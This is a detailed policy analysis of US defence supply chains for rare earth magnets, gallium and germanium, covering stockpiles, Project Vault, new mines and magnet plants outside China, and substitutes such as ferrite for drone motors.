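A real embargo would be harsher in some ways. The Pentagon announced its rules in advance and can waive or delay them. It also applied them to one group of buyers, while other American companies could keep using Chinese motors. If China stopped all sales, every maker of power tools, pumps and civilian drones would compete for the same few suppliers, and motor factories would lose their Chinese magnets and copper foil at the same time. But a government at war could pay any price, requisition parts and accept drones that an inspector would reject today. The delays of 2026 therefore can't be used to forecast wartime output.

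The staged rules may eventually separate the possible causes. The second-round drones, ordered in September 2026, can't contain Chinese motors or battery packs, but they may still contain Chinese magnets and cells if Inside Unmanned Systems reads the schedule correctly. Third-round drones can't contain those either. If companies deliver the second round on time and then fall behind in 2027, magnets or battery cells would be the most likely cause. Delays in the second round would suggest a problem with motor and battery assembly. Larger orders and the push for American-made parts could also cause delays, which will make the comparison less clear.

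## How long could stockpiles sustain production?

The United States has two reserves that could keep factories supplied if China cut off exports of critical minerals. The Pentagon owns the National Defense Stockpile and keeps it for war. Project Vault, which the Trump administration launched in February 2026, is meant mainly for civilian manufacturers. How long either would last depends on who draws on it and how much material still arrives from elsewhere.

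### How the Pentagon decides what to store

The stockpile's managers at the Defense Logistics Agency start from an imagined war. Keys (2023), in *Emergency Access to Strategic and Critical Materials*, describes the scenario for the Congressional Research Service, and GAO's *National Defense Stockpile* (2024), an audit by Congress's watchdog, explains the calculation:

1. The planners assume an emergency of four years, with one year of fighting and three of rebuilding. The current version combines a conventional war with China, an attack on the United States itself and a climate disaster.
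2. They estimate how much of each material manufacturers would need to replace lost weapons and to keep essential civilian goods, such as parts for the power grid, in production.
3. They estimate supply, allowing for how willing each foreign country would be to sell and how long deliveries would take.
4. They subtract supply from demand and check whether another material could do the job. What remains is the shortfall.

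Keys gives these results for 2023, when the stockpile held materials worth $912 million:

| Type of demand | Materials short | Value of shortfall | Stockpile's value as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 69 | $2.41 billion | 37.9% |
| Essential civilian | 24 | $12.21 billion | 7.5% |
| Total | 88 | $14.83 billion | 6.2% |

Some materials are short in both groups. The percentages overstate how much of the shortfall the stockpile could cover, because they divide the total value of the stockpile by the total value of the missing materials, and surplus zinc can't make up for a shortage of magnets. GAO gives higher totals for the same year, 99 materials and $18.5 billion, perhaps because Keys reports net figures.

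Both totals leave out many materials. The Pentagon wanted to model 263 but had enough data for only 148. Most of the other 115 have specifically military uses. Officials told GAO that contractors often don't know where a material comes from, or won't say for fear of losing their source to a competitor. The agency stopped surveying defence offices after only 1% of them answered in December 2019.

### What the stockpile holds

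After the Cold War, the Pentagon judged more than 99% of its stockpile to be surplus, and Congress authorised its sale. Most of the money for rebuilding the stockpile came in 2025, when Congress provided $2 billion, a sum mentioned at a March 2026 hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee. That is about twice what the stockpile was worth in 2023, but only about a ninth of GAO's $18.5 billion figure.

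The U.S. Geological Survey's *Rare Earths* (2026) has the clearest public figures for magnets. The Pentagon's list of possible purchases for fiscal year 2025 included 450 tonnes of neodymium-iron-boron magnet block, 300 tonnes of neodymium-praseodymium oxide and 60 tonnes of samarium-cobalt alloy. These are upper limits on purchases, so the amounts in stock may be much smaller.

One year's planned purchase of 450 tonnes of magnets would supply 7.5 to 22.5 million small quadcopters at 20 to 60 grams each, before losses in cutting. That would cover all the small attack drones Ukraine was expected to build in 2026. The samarium-cobalt alloy may matter more because missile makers are so vulnerable to a samarium shortage.

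Less public information is available on gallium and germanium. In written testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee, the Pentagon said the US depends on foreign sources for 100% of its gallium and called germanium a major constraint on defence optics. The details of some shortfalls are classified, as are parts of the data and the war plans behind them. *Mining for War* (Steichen 2025), a critical study of the stockpile for the Transition Security Project, says there is no public account of how much of these minerals the military uses.

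### Months of cover

The time a stock would last after a cut-off is

**months of cover = stock ÷ (monthly use − continuing supply)**

If continuing supply is at least as large as use, the stock never runs out. For gallium, figures for stocks and use are public, but the figure for continuing supply is not. American users held about 3,400 kilograms at the end of 2025 and had used 19,000 kilograms during the year, or 1,583 a month. The example below assumes, for illustration, that recycling and non-Chinese refiners would still provide 200 kilograms a month and that defence accounts for a fifth of normal use.

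| Who uses the gallium | Monthly use | Months of cover |
|---|---|---|
| Defence only, at the normal rate | 317 kg | 29 |
| Defence only, at three times the normal rate | 950 kg | 4.5 |
| Defence and civilian users, at the normal rate | 1,583 kg | 2.5 |
| Defence and civilian users, with defence use tripled | 2,217 kg | 1.7 |

The same 3,400 kilograms could last less than two months or more than two years. The longest estimate, 29 months, is also the most sensitive to changes in supply. It would drop to about 16 months if continuing supply fell from 200 to 100 kilograms a month.

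#### Priority orders

In the defence-only rows, civilian companies are assumed to hand over their gallium, which they would not normally do. GAO explains that under the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, the Pentagon can put a priority rating on a contract, and the supplier then has to serve it ahead of private customers. According to Keys, a 2012 executive order also lets the Pentagon control how materials are distributed in the civilian market during a national emergency. Congress renews most of these powers for a few years at a time, so they would have to be in force when the war began.

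In the wartime example, giving defence full priority raises cover from 1.7 months to 4.5 without adding any gallium. But a priority order can't change the gallium's form or bind a refiner in Japan. The Pentagon's plans also reserve material for essential civilian needs, which account for more than four-fifths of the shortfall in Keys's table.

Collins and Foss (2025) argue in *Critical Minerals and Materials Geoeconomics*, a paper for Rice University's Baker Institute, that a country in a long war must also keep much of its civilian economy running. For example, the Pentagon buys perhaps 2–3% as many semiconductors as the civilian market, so it depends on factories that civilian customers pay for. If those factories lost their materials, a stockpile sized for weapons alone would be too small.

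#### Getting material out

The President can release material from the stockpile in a war or national emergency. Since October 2021, a senior Pentagon official has also been able to release it for national defence. By September 2024, however, the department had not decided when the official should do so, and GAO found that the official had released nothing. The agency that runs American spy satellites had asked about carbon fibre in the stockpile because its only supplier, in Japan, was struggling to deliver. Delays in releasing material matter little over a four-year emergency, but they matter a lot when the stockpile would last less than two months.

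### Project Vault

Project Vault has far more money than the defence stockpile. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Launches $12 Billion Minerals Stockpile to Counter China* (2026) lists its funding as a $10 billion loan from the Export-Import Bank (EXIM), the government's export lender, and $1.67 billion of private capital. A private company, VaultCo, runs the reserve.

Manufacturers decide what goes into Project Vault. They commit to buying certain materials, pay a fee, and then withdraw set amounts each year (Fortnam 2026, *Project Vault Sends Positive Signals To Stakeholders But They Want More Details*; Center on Global Energy Policy, *Project Vault*). In a disruption, they can buy at prices agreed in advance. Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy warns that smaller manufacturers may not be able to afford the fee, even though shortages hurt them more. Many makers of drone parts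 are small enough to face this problem.

Weapon makers may be able to draw on the reserve too. The July 2026 executive order on defence supply chains leaves Project Vault untouched and provides for sales from it to defence contractors. But American officials have said that the reserve will also buy from China, and Sopcisak and colleagues point out that the order does not exempt the reserve's materials from other sourcing laws. From 1 January 2027, a missile maker would normally need a waiver to use a magnet from the reserve containing rare earths refined in China. China's ban on exports for American military use would also be an obstacle.

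By mid-October 2026 VaultCo had arranged financing but had not publicly confirmed any purchases. *Project Vault Moves from Concept to Execution* (Baskaran, 2026) reported in September that the commodity traders Glencore and Mercuria were committing $1 billion to buy minerals for the reserve. But the traders said the money would come from EXIM, according to *特朗普政府关键矿产储备计划迈出关键一步！首批美国制造商将获最高10亿美元贷款* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese report of an interview with VaultCo's executive chairman, Brett Lambert. Krishnan, who writes for a mining trade site, cites unnamed sources who say about 2,000 tons of cobalt are on their way to the reserve.

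Lambert expected to lend up to $1 billion to a first group of more than a dozen manufacturers. VaultCo will not name the manufacturers for now, and it keeps the quantities secret to avoid moving prices. Lambert was surprised by how specific the requests were, since companies asked for particular magnets, powders and alloys as well as metals.

The reserve's future also depends on Congress, because EXIM's authority was due to expire on 31 December 2026 without a renewal.

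### Reserves in other countries

Japan and South Korea measure their reserves in days of national consumption. Japan's state minerals agency, JOGMEC, has traditionally aimed to hold 60 days' worth of about three dozen minor metals, and since 2020 the government has allowed up to 180 days for the metals most at risk. South Korea announced in 2023 that it would raise its target from 54 days to 100. These figures are targets, and they cover civilian industry as well as defence. A full 60-day reserve would roughly match the nine weeks of gallium that American users held at the end of 2025.

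The European Union had no common reserve in 2025. In its RESourceEU plan that December, the European Commission proposed a trial of joint stockpiling for 2026.

China also has a state reserve but publishes no full account of it. It has less need to stockpile gallium or magnets, since it can keep its own output by stopping exports. The reserve matters more for metals China imports, such as copper and cobalt.

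### Is stockpiling worth it?

Stockpiling minor metals is cheap. Collins and Foss recommend holding 12 to 18 months of expected demand. For gallium, that would be 19 to 28.5 tonnes at the 2025 rate of use, which would cost $17–26 million at $900 a kilogram, the top of the European range in July 2025. The Center cites an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that a 60-day supply of copper for the United States would cost $4.9 billion. That would spend about 40% of Project Vault's budget on a metal whose supply China does not dominate.

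The National Defense Stockpile would struggle to find sellers of gallium. It has to buy from reliable sources, which in practice rules out China, and primary producers elsewhere make only about 7 tonnes a year in total. Filling the reserve from them would take nearly three years even if no one else bought any. A Chinese cut-off would make filling the reserve impossible, so the Pentagon would have to buy well before a war.

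#### Oxide, blocks or finished motors

The factories a country needs after a cut-off depend on the form of the material it has stockpiled. The 300 tonnes of rare earth oxide on the Pentagon's list would yield very roughly 800 tonnes of magnets, but only if plants outside China could process the oxide. Without enough of those plants, motor factories would stand idle even with the oxide in storage.

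Storing finished magnets avoids this problem, but a magnet made for one drone motor may not fit the next model. Storing magnet blocks is a compromise, since a workshop can cut them into many shapes.

Whole motors are even easier to use. A million quadcopters need four million motors, which would cost $48–100 million at the Chinese prices of $12 to $25 each that a former official gave. The Pentagon's sourcing rules now forbid buying Chinese motors for its drone programme, and American motors would cost $400–900 million. Collins and Foss also warn that components become outdated as technology advances. A reserve of motors therefore suits a country that expects war soon, while metal and block stay useful for longer.

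#### Buying without raising prices

Government buying can drive up the prices it is supposed to protect companies from. The effect depends on how large the purchase is compared with the market. For a small purchase,

**price rise (%) ≈ extra demand (%) ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)**

with both elasticities taken as positive numbers. Nineteen tonnes is 2.7% of the gallium the world uses in a year. With the Geological Survey's elasticities of 0.40 and 0.53, buying it within one year would raise the price by about 3%, provided that China sold freely. In a market without Chinese gallium, the same purchase would be nearly three times the yearly primary output, and the price could rise many times over.

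The Pentagon planned to buy more of several metals than the United States produces and imports in a full year, according to Cristina Belda of Argus Media, quoted by The Deep Dive (2026). In October 2026 the Aerospace Industries Association, which represents defence contractors, said it feared that the Project Vault reserve would compete with its members for scarce minerals, according to MiningMX's *US mineral stockpile could drive up prices, defence firms warn* (2026). EXIM replied that the reserve was a "shock absorber" and not a competitor.

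Both can be right, because filling a reserve raises prices and selling from it lowers them. Collins and Foss therefore suggest spreading purchases over time. That protects manufacturers in peacetime but leaves the country with a smaller reserve if war comes early.

### The 2026 war with Iran

On 27 February 2026, the US government asked mining companies how fast they could develop mines for tungsten and 12 other elements (S&P Global, 2026). American attacks on Iran began the next day, which gave the government an immediate reason to ask what it would take to replace used munitions. In the first week of the war, the Pentagon announced a $27 million investment in American antimony production.

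Industry experts named tungsten, antimony, gallium and germanium as the materials most likely to run short. Peter Clausi, director of the Critical Minerals Institute in Toronto, said that the United States could not build new weapons if it was running out of tungsten and antimony and had no access to gallium or germanium. He gave no quantities, and his institute exists to draw attention to such minerals. President Trump said the country had plenty of ammunition. Outsiders cannot check either statement because the size of military stocks is classified. S&P Global identified no missile maker that had stopped work for lack of metal.

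The list of metals shows that a missile war strains different supplies from a drone war. Two of the metals, tungsten and antimony, are used in ammunition, while the magnets in small drone motors were not among the main concerns. New mines would have opened far too late to help, so manufacturers replacing munitions during the war could use only metal they already had or could still buy.

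## How fast can supply outside China grow?

A stockpile has to last until other suppliers can replace China, and how long that takes depends on the slowest step between ore and finished part. By late 2026, companies outside China were separating plenty of neodymium, but new American equipment was only starting to produce heavy rare earths, and most of the planned magnet capacity had not been built. The table lists the main rare earth projects, with quarterly output multiplied by four to give an annual rate. NdPr stands for neodymium and praseodymium.

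| Project | Product | Late 2026 | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lynas, Australia and Malaysia | NdPr | 8,300 t a year | – |
| MP Materials, California | NdPr | 4,100 t a year | 6,500 t a year |
| MP Materials, California | Dysprosium and terbium | First equipment running | 200 t a year |
| Iluka, Western Australia | Light and heavy rare earths | Refinery 65% built | – |
| MP Materials, Fort Worth | Magnets | First sales due; 1,000 t capacity | 3,000 t a year |
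| MP Materials, "10X" plant | Magnets | Not built | 7,000 t a year, from late 2028 |
| Vulcan Elements, North Carolina | Magnets | Main plant under construction | 10,000 t a year |

### Mining and light rare earths

MP Materials runs the only working rare earth mine in the United States, Mountain Pass in California. It produced 1,018 tonnes of NdPr in the third quarter of 2026, 41% more than a year earlier, according to Griffin's *What MP Materials (MP) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (2026). The Australian company Lynas, the largest producer outside China, made 2,082 tonnes that quarter, according to International Business Times' *Lynas Shares Reverse Early Slide to Close Up 4%* (2026).

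That totals about 12,400 tonnes of NdPr oxide a year. Making 10,000 tonnes of magnets takes a little under 4,000 tonnes of the oxide, according to *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership*, a Payne Institute commentary by Kannan, Handler and Lange (2025). The two companies could therefore supply enough oxide for about 31,000 tonnes of magnets a year, while all the magnet makers outside China produce about 21,000. MP's present oxide output alone would be enough for all the magnet plants it plans to have by the end of the decade.

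Much of this supply passes through one Lynas plant in Kuantan, Malaysia. The plant was due to close for about a month of maintenance at the end of 2026, which would reduce output by about 700 tonnes of NdPr at the September rate. Politics could also disrupt supply. In July 2026 Malaysia said it would review a $96 million deal under which Lynas supplies the Pentagon from Kuantan, according to *Lynas, South Korean magnet maker sign deal for Malaysia factory* (2026). *Lynas' Pentagon rare earth supply deal draws Malaysia scrutiny* (Mining Weekly, 2026) reports that a Malaysian parliamentary group was also examining the deal's implications for the country's foreign policy.

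### Why private companies held back

The previous owner of Mountain Pass, Molycorp, went bankrupt in 2015 after rare earth prices fell. Oversupply pushed prices down again in 2024, and MP received $47 a kilogram for its NdPr in the third quarter, according to Argus Media's *MP ups NdPr oxide and REO output in 3Q*. MP's production costs at the time were $50–60 a kilogram. Chinese producers may have expanded for their own reasons, but investors in rival companies lose money whether or not the Chinese government intended to harm those companies.

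The price a new plant needs is

**break-even price = running cost per kilogram + (yearly return investors require ÷ yearly output)**

Suppose a company is considering spending $1 billion on a mine and refinery that would make 5,000 tonnes of NdPr a year at a running cost of $50 a kilogram. Its investors want a return of $150 million a year, or $30 a kilogram, so the break-even price is $80. The next table shows the gain or loss after that return, with and without a government promise to make up the difference whenever the market price is below $110.

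| Market price once the plant is open | Without a floor | With a $110 floor | Yearly cost to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | +$100 million | +$150 million | $50 million |
| $50 | –$150 million | +$150 million | $300 million |

Without the price floor, the plant is worth building only if investors put the chance of a price collapse below 40%. China can therefore deter them without actually selling at low prices, as long as they think a collapse is likely enough. The floor removes this threat because the market price no longer matters to the investors.

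A construction grant works less well because it lowers the $30 capital cost but not the $50 operating cost. Even if the grant paid for the whole plant, the owner would lose money at the 2024 price. Kannan and colleagues point to the Jervois cobalt mine in Idaho, which had Pentagon grant support but still suspended operations when the price of cobalt was low.

Japan responded differently to the 2010 embargo, by financing a supplier. The trading house Sojitz and the state minerals agency JOGMEC lent Lynas $250 million in 2011 and eased the repayment terms when prices slumped. Lynas survived the years in which Molycorp went bankrupt. In 2023 Sojitz and JOGMEC invested another A$200 million in return for up to 65% of the dysprosium and terbium from Lynas's Australian ore. This secured Japan a supplier, but it took more than a decade. Lynas has since moved towards price floors too, and they now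 cover more than half of its output.

### The Pentagon's deal with MP Materials

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave MP most of the protections in the example, and several more. Kannan and colleagues list the terms:

- The Pentagon buys $400 million of preferred shares, with warrants for more, which together amount to about 15% of the company.
- For ten years it pays MP the difference whenever NdPr sells below $110 a kilogram. The guarantee covers material that MP stores or turns into its own magnets as well as what it sells.
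- It commits to buying 7,000 tonnes of magnets a year for ten years, the whole planned output of the 10X plant, for military use or resale.
- It lends $150 million for separating heavy rare earths.
- In good years it takes the first $30 million of earnings above $140 million, and half of everything above $170 million.

JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs committed $1 billion to the 10X plant at the same time, and Apple put $500 million into the existing plant within a week. The warrants let the Pentagon buy shares at $30.03, according to *MP Materials lands multi-billion Pentagon deal* (2025). The shares traded at $63 two weeks after the announcement.

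The price floor took effect in October 2025 and now costs the government little because prices have risen. For the last quarter of 2026, MP expected to sell about 1,000 tonnes at around $100 a kilogram and to receive roughly $8 a kilogram from the government, or $8 million in total. The floor is meant to protect against Chinese price cuts, which is also when it would cost taxpayers the most. At $51 a kilogram, the average price MP got in 2024, the same sales would cost them $59 million.

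The deal's guarantee for one company makes it harder for its rivals to compete, although Kannan and colleagues note that competitors publicly supported the deal and called for more intervention. Kannan and colleagues also doubt that ten years will be enough if China keeps prices low.

### Heavy rare earths

Production of dysprosium and terbium is further behind. MP had aimed to start commissioning its new separation plant in mid-2026 (MP Materials (2025)). By November the first circuits were running, and the company expected commercial-scale output before the end of the year. Michael Rosenthal, its chief operating officer, warned that even a minor disruption to such equipment can cause a delay of several weeks.

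The plant is designed for about 200 tonnes of the two metals a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon-Backed MP Materials to Start Rare Earths Plant in 2026* (2025). Mountain Pass cannot supply that much, because only 0.03% of the rare earth content of its ore is dysprosium. Even after MP enlarges the mine, it could recover less than 20 tonnes a year. The rest has to come from recycled magnets and other companies' ore, but China and Myanmar account for more than 99% of notable production from the clays richest in heavy rare earths. In late 2026, MP had several hundred tons of its own partly processed material in storage, after selling some to a customer that was short of supply.

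Kannan and colleagues estimate that 10,000 tonnes of high-performance magnets need 50 to 1,000 tonnes of heavy rare earths, depending on the magnet. The 200 tonnes from MP's plant would therefore cover between a fifth and four times what MP needs for its own magnet production.

Lynas began separating dysprosium in Malaysia in 2025, but its expansion there has gone over budget (Gao 2026, *Lynas says Malaysia heavy rare earth project has gone over budget*). The Pentagon promised $258 million towards a Lynas heavy rare earth refinery in Texas, but by August 2025 the company was no longer sure it would build the refinery. By October 2026, Iluka had spent A$1.24 billion on its own refinery, which has a budget of up to A$1.8 billion (International Business Times 2026, *Iluka Shares Rise 8% as Mineral Sands Miner Hits Rare Earths Milestones*).

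Samarium may be the most serious gap for missile makers because they depend on it so heavily. MP expects to produce its first samarium in the first half of 2028.

### Metal, alloy and magnets

Few companies outside China turn oxide into metal. MP has sent part of its oxide to a firm in Vietnam for this step, and its Fort Worth plant is meant to make metal and alloy as well as magnets. Less Common Metals in Britain is one of the few established independent producers. Iluka has bought metal-making equipment and in 2026 produced its first commercial-scale dysprosium and terbium metal. It evidently used other companies' oxide, since its own refinery is unfinished.

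MP's plant in Fort Worth shows why a magnet factory takes longer to start selling than to build. In July 2025 observers expected production by the end of that year. MP then had to qualify its magnets, or prove to General Motors that they met the specification, and it planned to ship the first saleable ones in the last quarter of 2026. Ryan Corbett, the finance chief, told investors that volumes would stay modest until the second half of 2027, because customers will first use up the magnets they already have and then switch one model at a time. Both qualification and the switch to new magnets would be faster in a war, since an army could accept magnets with less testing.

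Other plants add smaller amounts. Germany's Vacuumschmelze opened one in South Carolina in 2025, and Canada's Neo Performance Materials opened one in Estonia, designed to produce 2,000 tonnes a year at first. *Lynas expands global footprint, eyes new rare earths supply deals* (Smith, 2026) reports that Lynas has agreed to build a factory in Malaysia with a South Korean magnet maker and also wants a magnet facility in the United States.

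### Vulcan Elements

The largest planned American rival to MP is Vulcan Elements, a start-up in North Carolina. In November 2025 the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital agreed to lend it $620 million, and the Commerce Department granted it $50 million in exchange for a stake. Vulcan said it would build a plant to make 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year. It is building the 1.1-million-square-foot factory in Benson.

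In September 2026 Vulcan won a contract to supply motor magnets for SkyFoundry, the Army's project to mass-produce small drones in the United States. Its chief executive, John Maslin, said Vulcan won because it was "decoupled" from China (Demarest 2026, *Vulcan supplying rare-earth magnets for Army drone push*). The contract matters more as proof that Vulcan can make drone magnets than as a source of income. The million drones the Army wants would use 20 to 60 tonnes of magnets in total, less than 1% of one year's planned output at Benson, so the plant will need carmakers and other civilian customers to cover its costs.

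Congress has been asking how Vulcan got the loan. Donald Trump Jr. is a partner in 1789 Capital, a venture firm that took an undisclosed stake in Vulcan about three months before the Pentagon announced the loan. In *The White House Intervened to Get a $620 Million Deal*, a ProPublica investigation based on interviews and Pentagon records, Faturechi (2026) found that the request for the loan came from Peter Navarro, a White House adviser and friend of Trump Jr. A Pentagon official said Vulcan was the only one of the dozens of companies under consideration that owed its deal to a top presidential aide.

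Everyone involved denies favouritism. Navarro called the report "fake news on steroids". Trump Jr.'s spokesperson said Trump Jr. had not talked to Navarro about Vulcan. 1789 Capital said it learned of the loan when it was announced, and the Pentagon said it judged the deal on its merits. Vulcan says it never asked its investors to help with the loan.

Public Trust Tracker's *$620M Pentagon loan to Vulcan Elements* (2026) describes what happened next. In March 2026 Republicans on a House subcommittee blocked a Democratic motion to subpoena Trump Jr. In June, after the ProPublica report, five Democratic lawmakers asked the White House whether Navarro had acted at someone else's direction. In August two of the five and two other Democrats asked the Pentagon's inspector general to review all defence awards to companies tied to the Trump family. Vulcan answered questions from two House committees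 in September. On 4 December ProPublica reported that the Commerce Department had paid out the first $35 million of its grant to Vulcan under a waiver, because the company had spent only about $42 million of the required $50 million on specified equipment. Committees under the new majority can issue subpoenas once Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

For magnet supply, the loan's status matters most. It is a conditional commitment, and no payment had come to light as of late October 2026, according to *Pentagon loan commitment to Vulcan Elements* (2026) by Follow the Grift, a site that campaigns against the Trump family's business dealings. An investigation could delay the money and therefore the factory. If the Pentagon picked suppliers for their connections, the companies best able to make magnets might go without funding, which would be a poor sign for the programme as a whole.

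### Motors and other drone parts

American motor production has further to grow than magnet production. If the Army buys its million quadcopters over two to three years, it will need 1.3 to 2 million motors a year. A former official guessed that the country could make about 100,000 a year in late 2025.

In August 2026 the Pentagon conditionally committed up to $820 million to Performance Drone Works (PDW), a drone maker in Huntsville, Alabama. That is about three-quarters of the Drone Dominance Program's budget. TechRadar's *America pours $820 million into homegrown drone parts* reports that PDW will expand its 90,000-square-foot factory and work with local partners to make propulsion systems, power controls and vision systems for drones of up to 55 pounds. PDW had to meet financial, legal and technical conditions before it could draw the money, and the announcement did not specify how many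 motors it would make.

The Army has also opened its own depots to drone-part production, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Opens Depots To Drone Part Production To Fill Massive Demand*. The depots already have workers and machines, so they might add output sooner than a company that must first finalize a loan. Winding motors is simple compared with separating dysprosium. If the orders last, motor production should catch up in a year or two, though the new lines will need magnets of the right shape.

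### Gallium and germanium

The biggest gallium project is in Western Australia, where Alcoa and Japanese partners plan a plant beside one of Alcoa's alumina refineries, with money from the American and Australian governments. The White House put the plant's capacity at 100 tonnes a year when it announced the investment in October 2025. That is about 14 times what all countries outside China now produce, and five times American consumption. In Greece, the metals company Metlen plans 50 tonnes a year by 2028.

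One plant of this kind would therefore end the American gallium shortage, at least for raw metal. Alcoa hoped to start at the end of 2026, but CSIS researchers expected such projects to reach full capacity in mid-2027 at the earliest. Until then, output outside China remains at a few tonnes.

Germanium supply is growing more slowly and in smaller amounts. In late 2024, a state-owned company in the Democratic Republic of Congo began shipping germanium concentrate from old mine waste to the Belgian refiner Umicore. South Korea's Korea Zinc signed a preliminary supply agreement with Lockheed Martin in 2025 and plans to make about 10 tonnes a year from 2028, enough for roughly a million small thermal cameras if none is lost in grinding. In December 2025 it also announced that it would take over the smelter in Clarksville, Tennessee, and build a new one there, with the US government as an investor.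 The new smelter is due to start operating in stages from 2029.

### What still comes from China

Some of the new plants depend on China for their equipment, their raw material or the people who know how to run them. Few companies outside China make the gallium resin or the machines that diffuse heavy rare earths into magnets. MP says it avoids critical Chinese equipment, but it sold most of its ore concentrate to China until tariffs stopped the trade in April 2025. The Chinese company Shenghe was still one of MP's largest shareholders in July 2025.

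Engineers may be the hardest of these to replace. China has taken away the passports of some of its rare earth specialists to keep them from building up the industry abroad, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *MP Materials Deal Marks a Significant Shift in US Rare Earths Policy*. A company without experienced staff has to learn by trial and error how to keep a separation plant's many stages in balance.

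The Center on Global Energy Policy sees Brazil, which has the Serra Verde mine and a project by the company Aclara, as the best near-term alternative to China and Myanmar for heavy rare earth ore. It suggests that American government lenders finance the expansion of both and have MP separate the material.

### When could defence do without China?

The optimists compare new capacity with military demand. The Center expects MP's two magnet plants to meet projected American defence needs by the end of the decade, with enough left over for civilian customers. In 2025, Amoah, Bazilian and colleagues estimated that closing the gaps would take two to four years, which would be between 2027 and 2029.

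Sceptics answer that a total in tonnes doesn't show which ingredients are missing. Kannan and colleagues expect MP's deal to meet defence needs for the foreseeable future, but only if MP can obtain the heavy rare earths, and they think dependence on foreign sources will remain. Schedules have also slipped. MP made its first magnet sales about a year after outsiders had expected production to start.

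The two sides disagree less once each material has its own date. These are rough estimates based on the companies' schedules, with no allowance for further delays:

| Need | Earliest plausible date without China | What could delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary magnets for small attack drones | 2027 | Few factories make thin, curved magnets |
| Small motors in the hundreds of thousands | 2027–28 | Loans and orders that fall through |
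| Gallium for radars | 2027–28 | Chinese resin; too few plants to purify the metal |
| Heat-resistant magnets for larger weapons | 2028–29 | Lack of heavy rare earth ore |
| Samarium magnets for missiles | 2028–29 | Only one or two new sources |
| Germanium for military optics | 2028–29 | Small projects with late start dates |
| Magnets for all civilian users | After 2035 | Too few magnet plants, even on present plans |

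The first row is the safest because 7 million quadcopters need less than half of what MP's existing plant can make, and Japanese factories could supply them too. The rows for larger weapons are the most likely to slip, since each depends on a process that someone outside China is running at scale for the first time.

Civilian demand is much larger. American users needed over 16,000 tonnes of high-performance magnets in 2020, counting those inside imported goods, and demand has grown since. All of MP's planned capacity would cover about 60% of the 2020 figure. The IEA projects that China will still dominate refining in 2035.

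## Can designers do without these materials?

Heavy rare earths, samarium and germanium will probably stay scarce outside China until 2028 or later, so weapon designers have good reason to use less of them. In the bottleneck formula, substitution lowers the amount of a material that each machine needs. Substitutes usually add weight, produce more heat or give a worse image, and these drawbacks matter less in some weapons than in others.

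### What makes a good motor magnet

A magnet's remanence, measured in tesla, is the magnetism it keeps after the magnetising field is removed. Higher remanence gives a motor more torque for the same current. Coercivity, measured in kiloamperes per metre, is the opposing field a magnet can withstand before it loses its magnetism. Motor magnets need it because the motor's own coils produce an opposing field, which is strongest at full throttle. The energy product combines remanence and coercivity, and UST Media explains that a higher energy product lets a designer use less magnet material. Every magnet also has a temperature above which it weakens permanently.

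If the coercivity is high enough, the energy product follows from the remanence:

**energy product ≈ remanence² ÷ (4 × μ₀)**

Here μ₀ is a physical constant, 4π × 10⁻⁷. EEC's catalogue sheet *NEODYMIUM IRON BORON MAGNETS* (2025) gives a typical remanence of 1.46 tesla for the N52 grade. The formula then gives 424 kilojoules per cubic metre, close to the 414 listed in the catalogue. A ferrite magnet, a cheap ceramic made mainly of iron oxide, reaches a remanence of about 0.45 tesla, which gives only 40 kilojoules per cubic metre.

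| Magnet | Remanence (tesla) | Coercivity (kA/m) | Energy product (kJ/m³) | Heat limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NdFeB | 1.0–1.46 | 950 or more | 240–440 | 80–200°C, by grade |
| Samarium-cobalt | 0.9–1.15 | 1,000 or more | 160–250 | about 300°C |
| Ferrite | 0.4–0.45 | 250–400 | 30–40 | about 250°C |
| Iron nitride (maker's estimates) | 1.0–1.5 | 320–400 at most | – | breaks down above roughly 200°C |

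The NdFeB energy range comes from IEEE Spectrum's *How To Build EV Motors Without Rare Earth Elements* (2024). Andy Blackburn, then head of the American company Niron Magnetics, gave Donaldson the iron nitride figures for remanence and coercivity in an interview for *Freedom from rare earth magnets?* The other figures are typical catalogue values.

The table gives no energy product for iron nitride because the formula doesn't work for it. A 1.2-tesla magnet must withstand a demagnetizing field of about 480 kA/m to deliver its full energy product, and iron nitride would start to lose its magnetism in a weaker field. Blackburn argued that the gap between iron nitride and neodymium magnets narrows in a hot motor, since neodymium magnets lose coercivity as they warm up.

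### What a weaker magnet costs a drone

Torque rises in proportion to the strength of the magnets, as a student project, MIT's *Design of a low mass high torque brushless motor*, derives. For a given density of current in the coils, its formula reduces to

**torque ∝ remanence × radius² × length**

Replacing the N52 magnets in a 56-gram FPV motor with ferrite cuts remanence from 1.46 to 0.45 tesla, so the motor loses more than two-thirds of its torque. Raising the current 3.2 times would restore the torque but produce ten times the heat, which would burn out the coils. A larger motor could also restore the torque, but making it 3.2 times as long would bring its weight to about 180 grams. Making it 1.8 times as wide instead would bring it to about 100 grams, because torque grows with the square of the radius while the weight of a thin ring grows only with the radius.

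Four ferrite motors would therefore add roughly 180 to 500 grams. A drone that weighs 2.5 kilograms at take-off, including a 1-kilogram warhead, would need a warhead 18–50% lighter to keep the same total weight. If it kept the whole warhead, hovering would take 11–31% more power and flight time would fall by 10–24%, because hover power rises with weight to the power of 1.5. Ferrite drones could fly, but the army would need more of them for the same effect.

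Ferrite also loses coercivity in the cold, unlike neodymium magnets, so applying hard throttle in freezing weather could permanently weaken the motor.

Motor design can recover some of the loss. *Reduction of Torque Ripple for Outer-Rotor-Type Segment PM motor with Ferrite Magnet* (Yoshida, Tajima and Sakurai, 2025) proposes a drone motor whose rotor uses separate magnet segments set against iron. For the same target torque, the segmented rotor needs about 1,600 cubic millimetres of neodymium magnet instead of 3,900. The torque is less even, so the design uses ferrite and an asymmetric rotor to smooth it.

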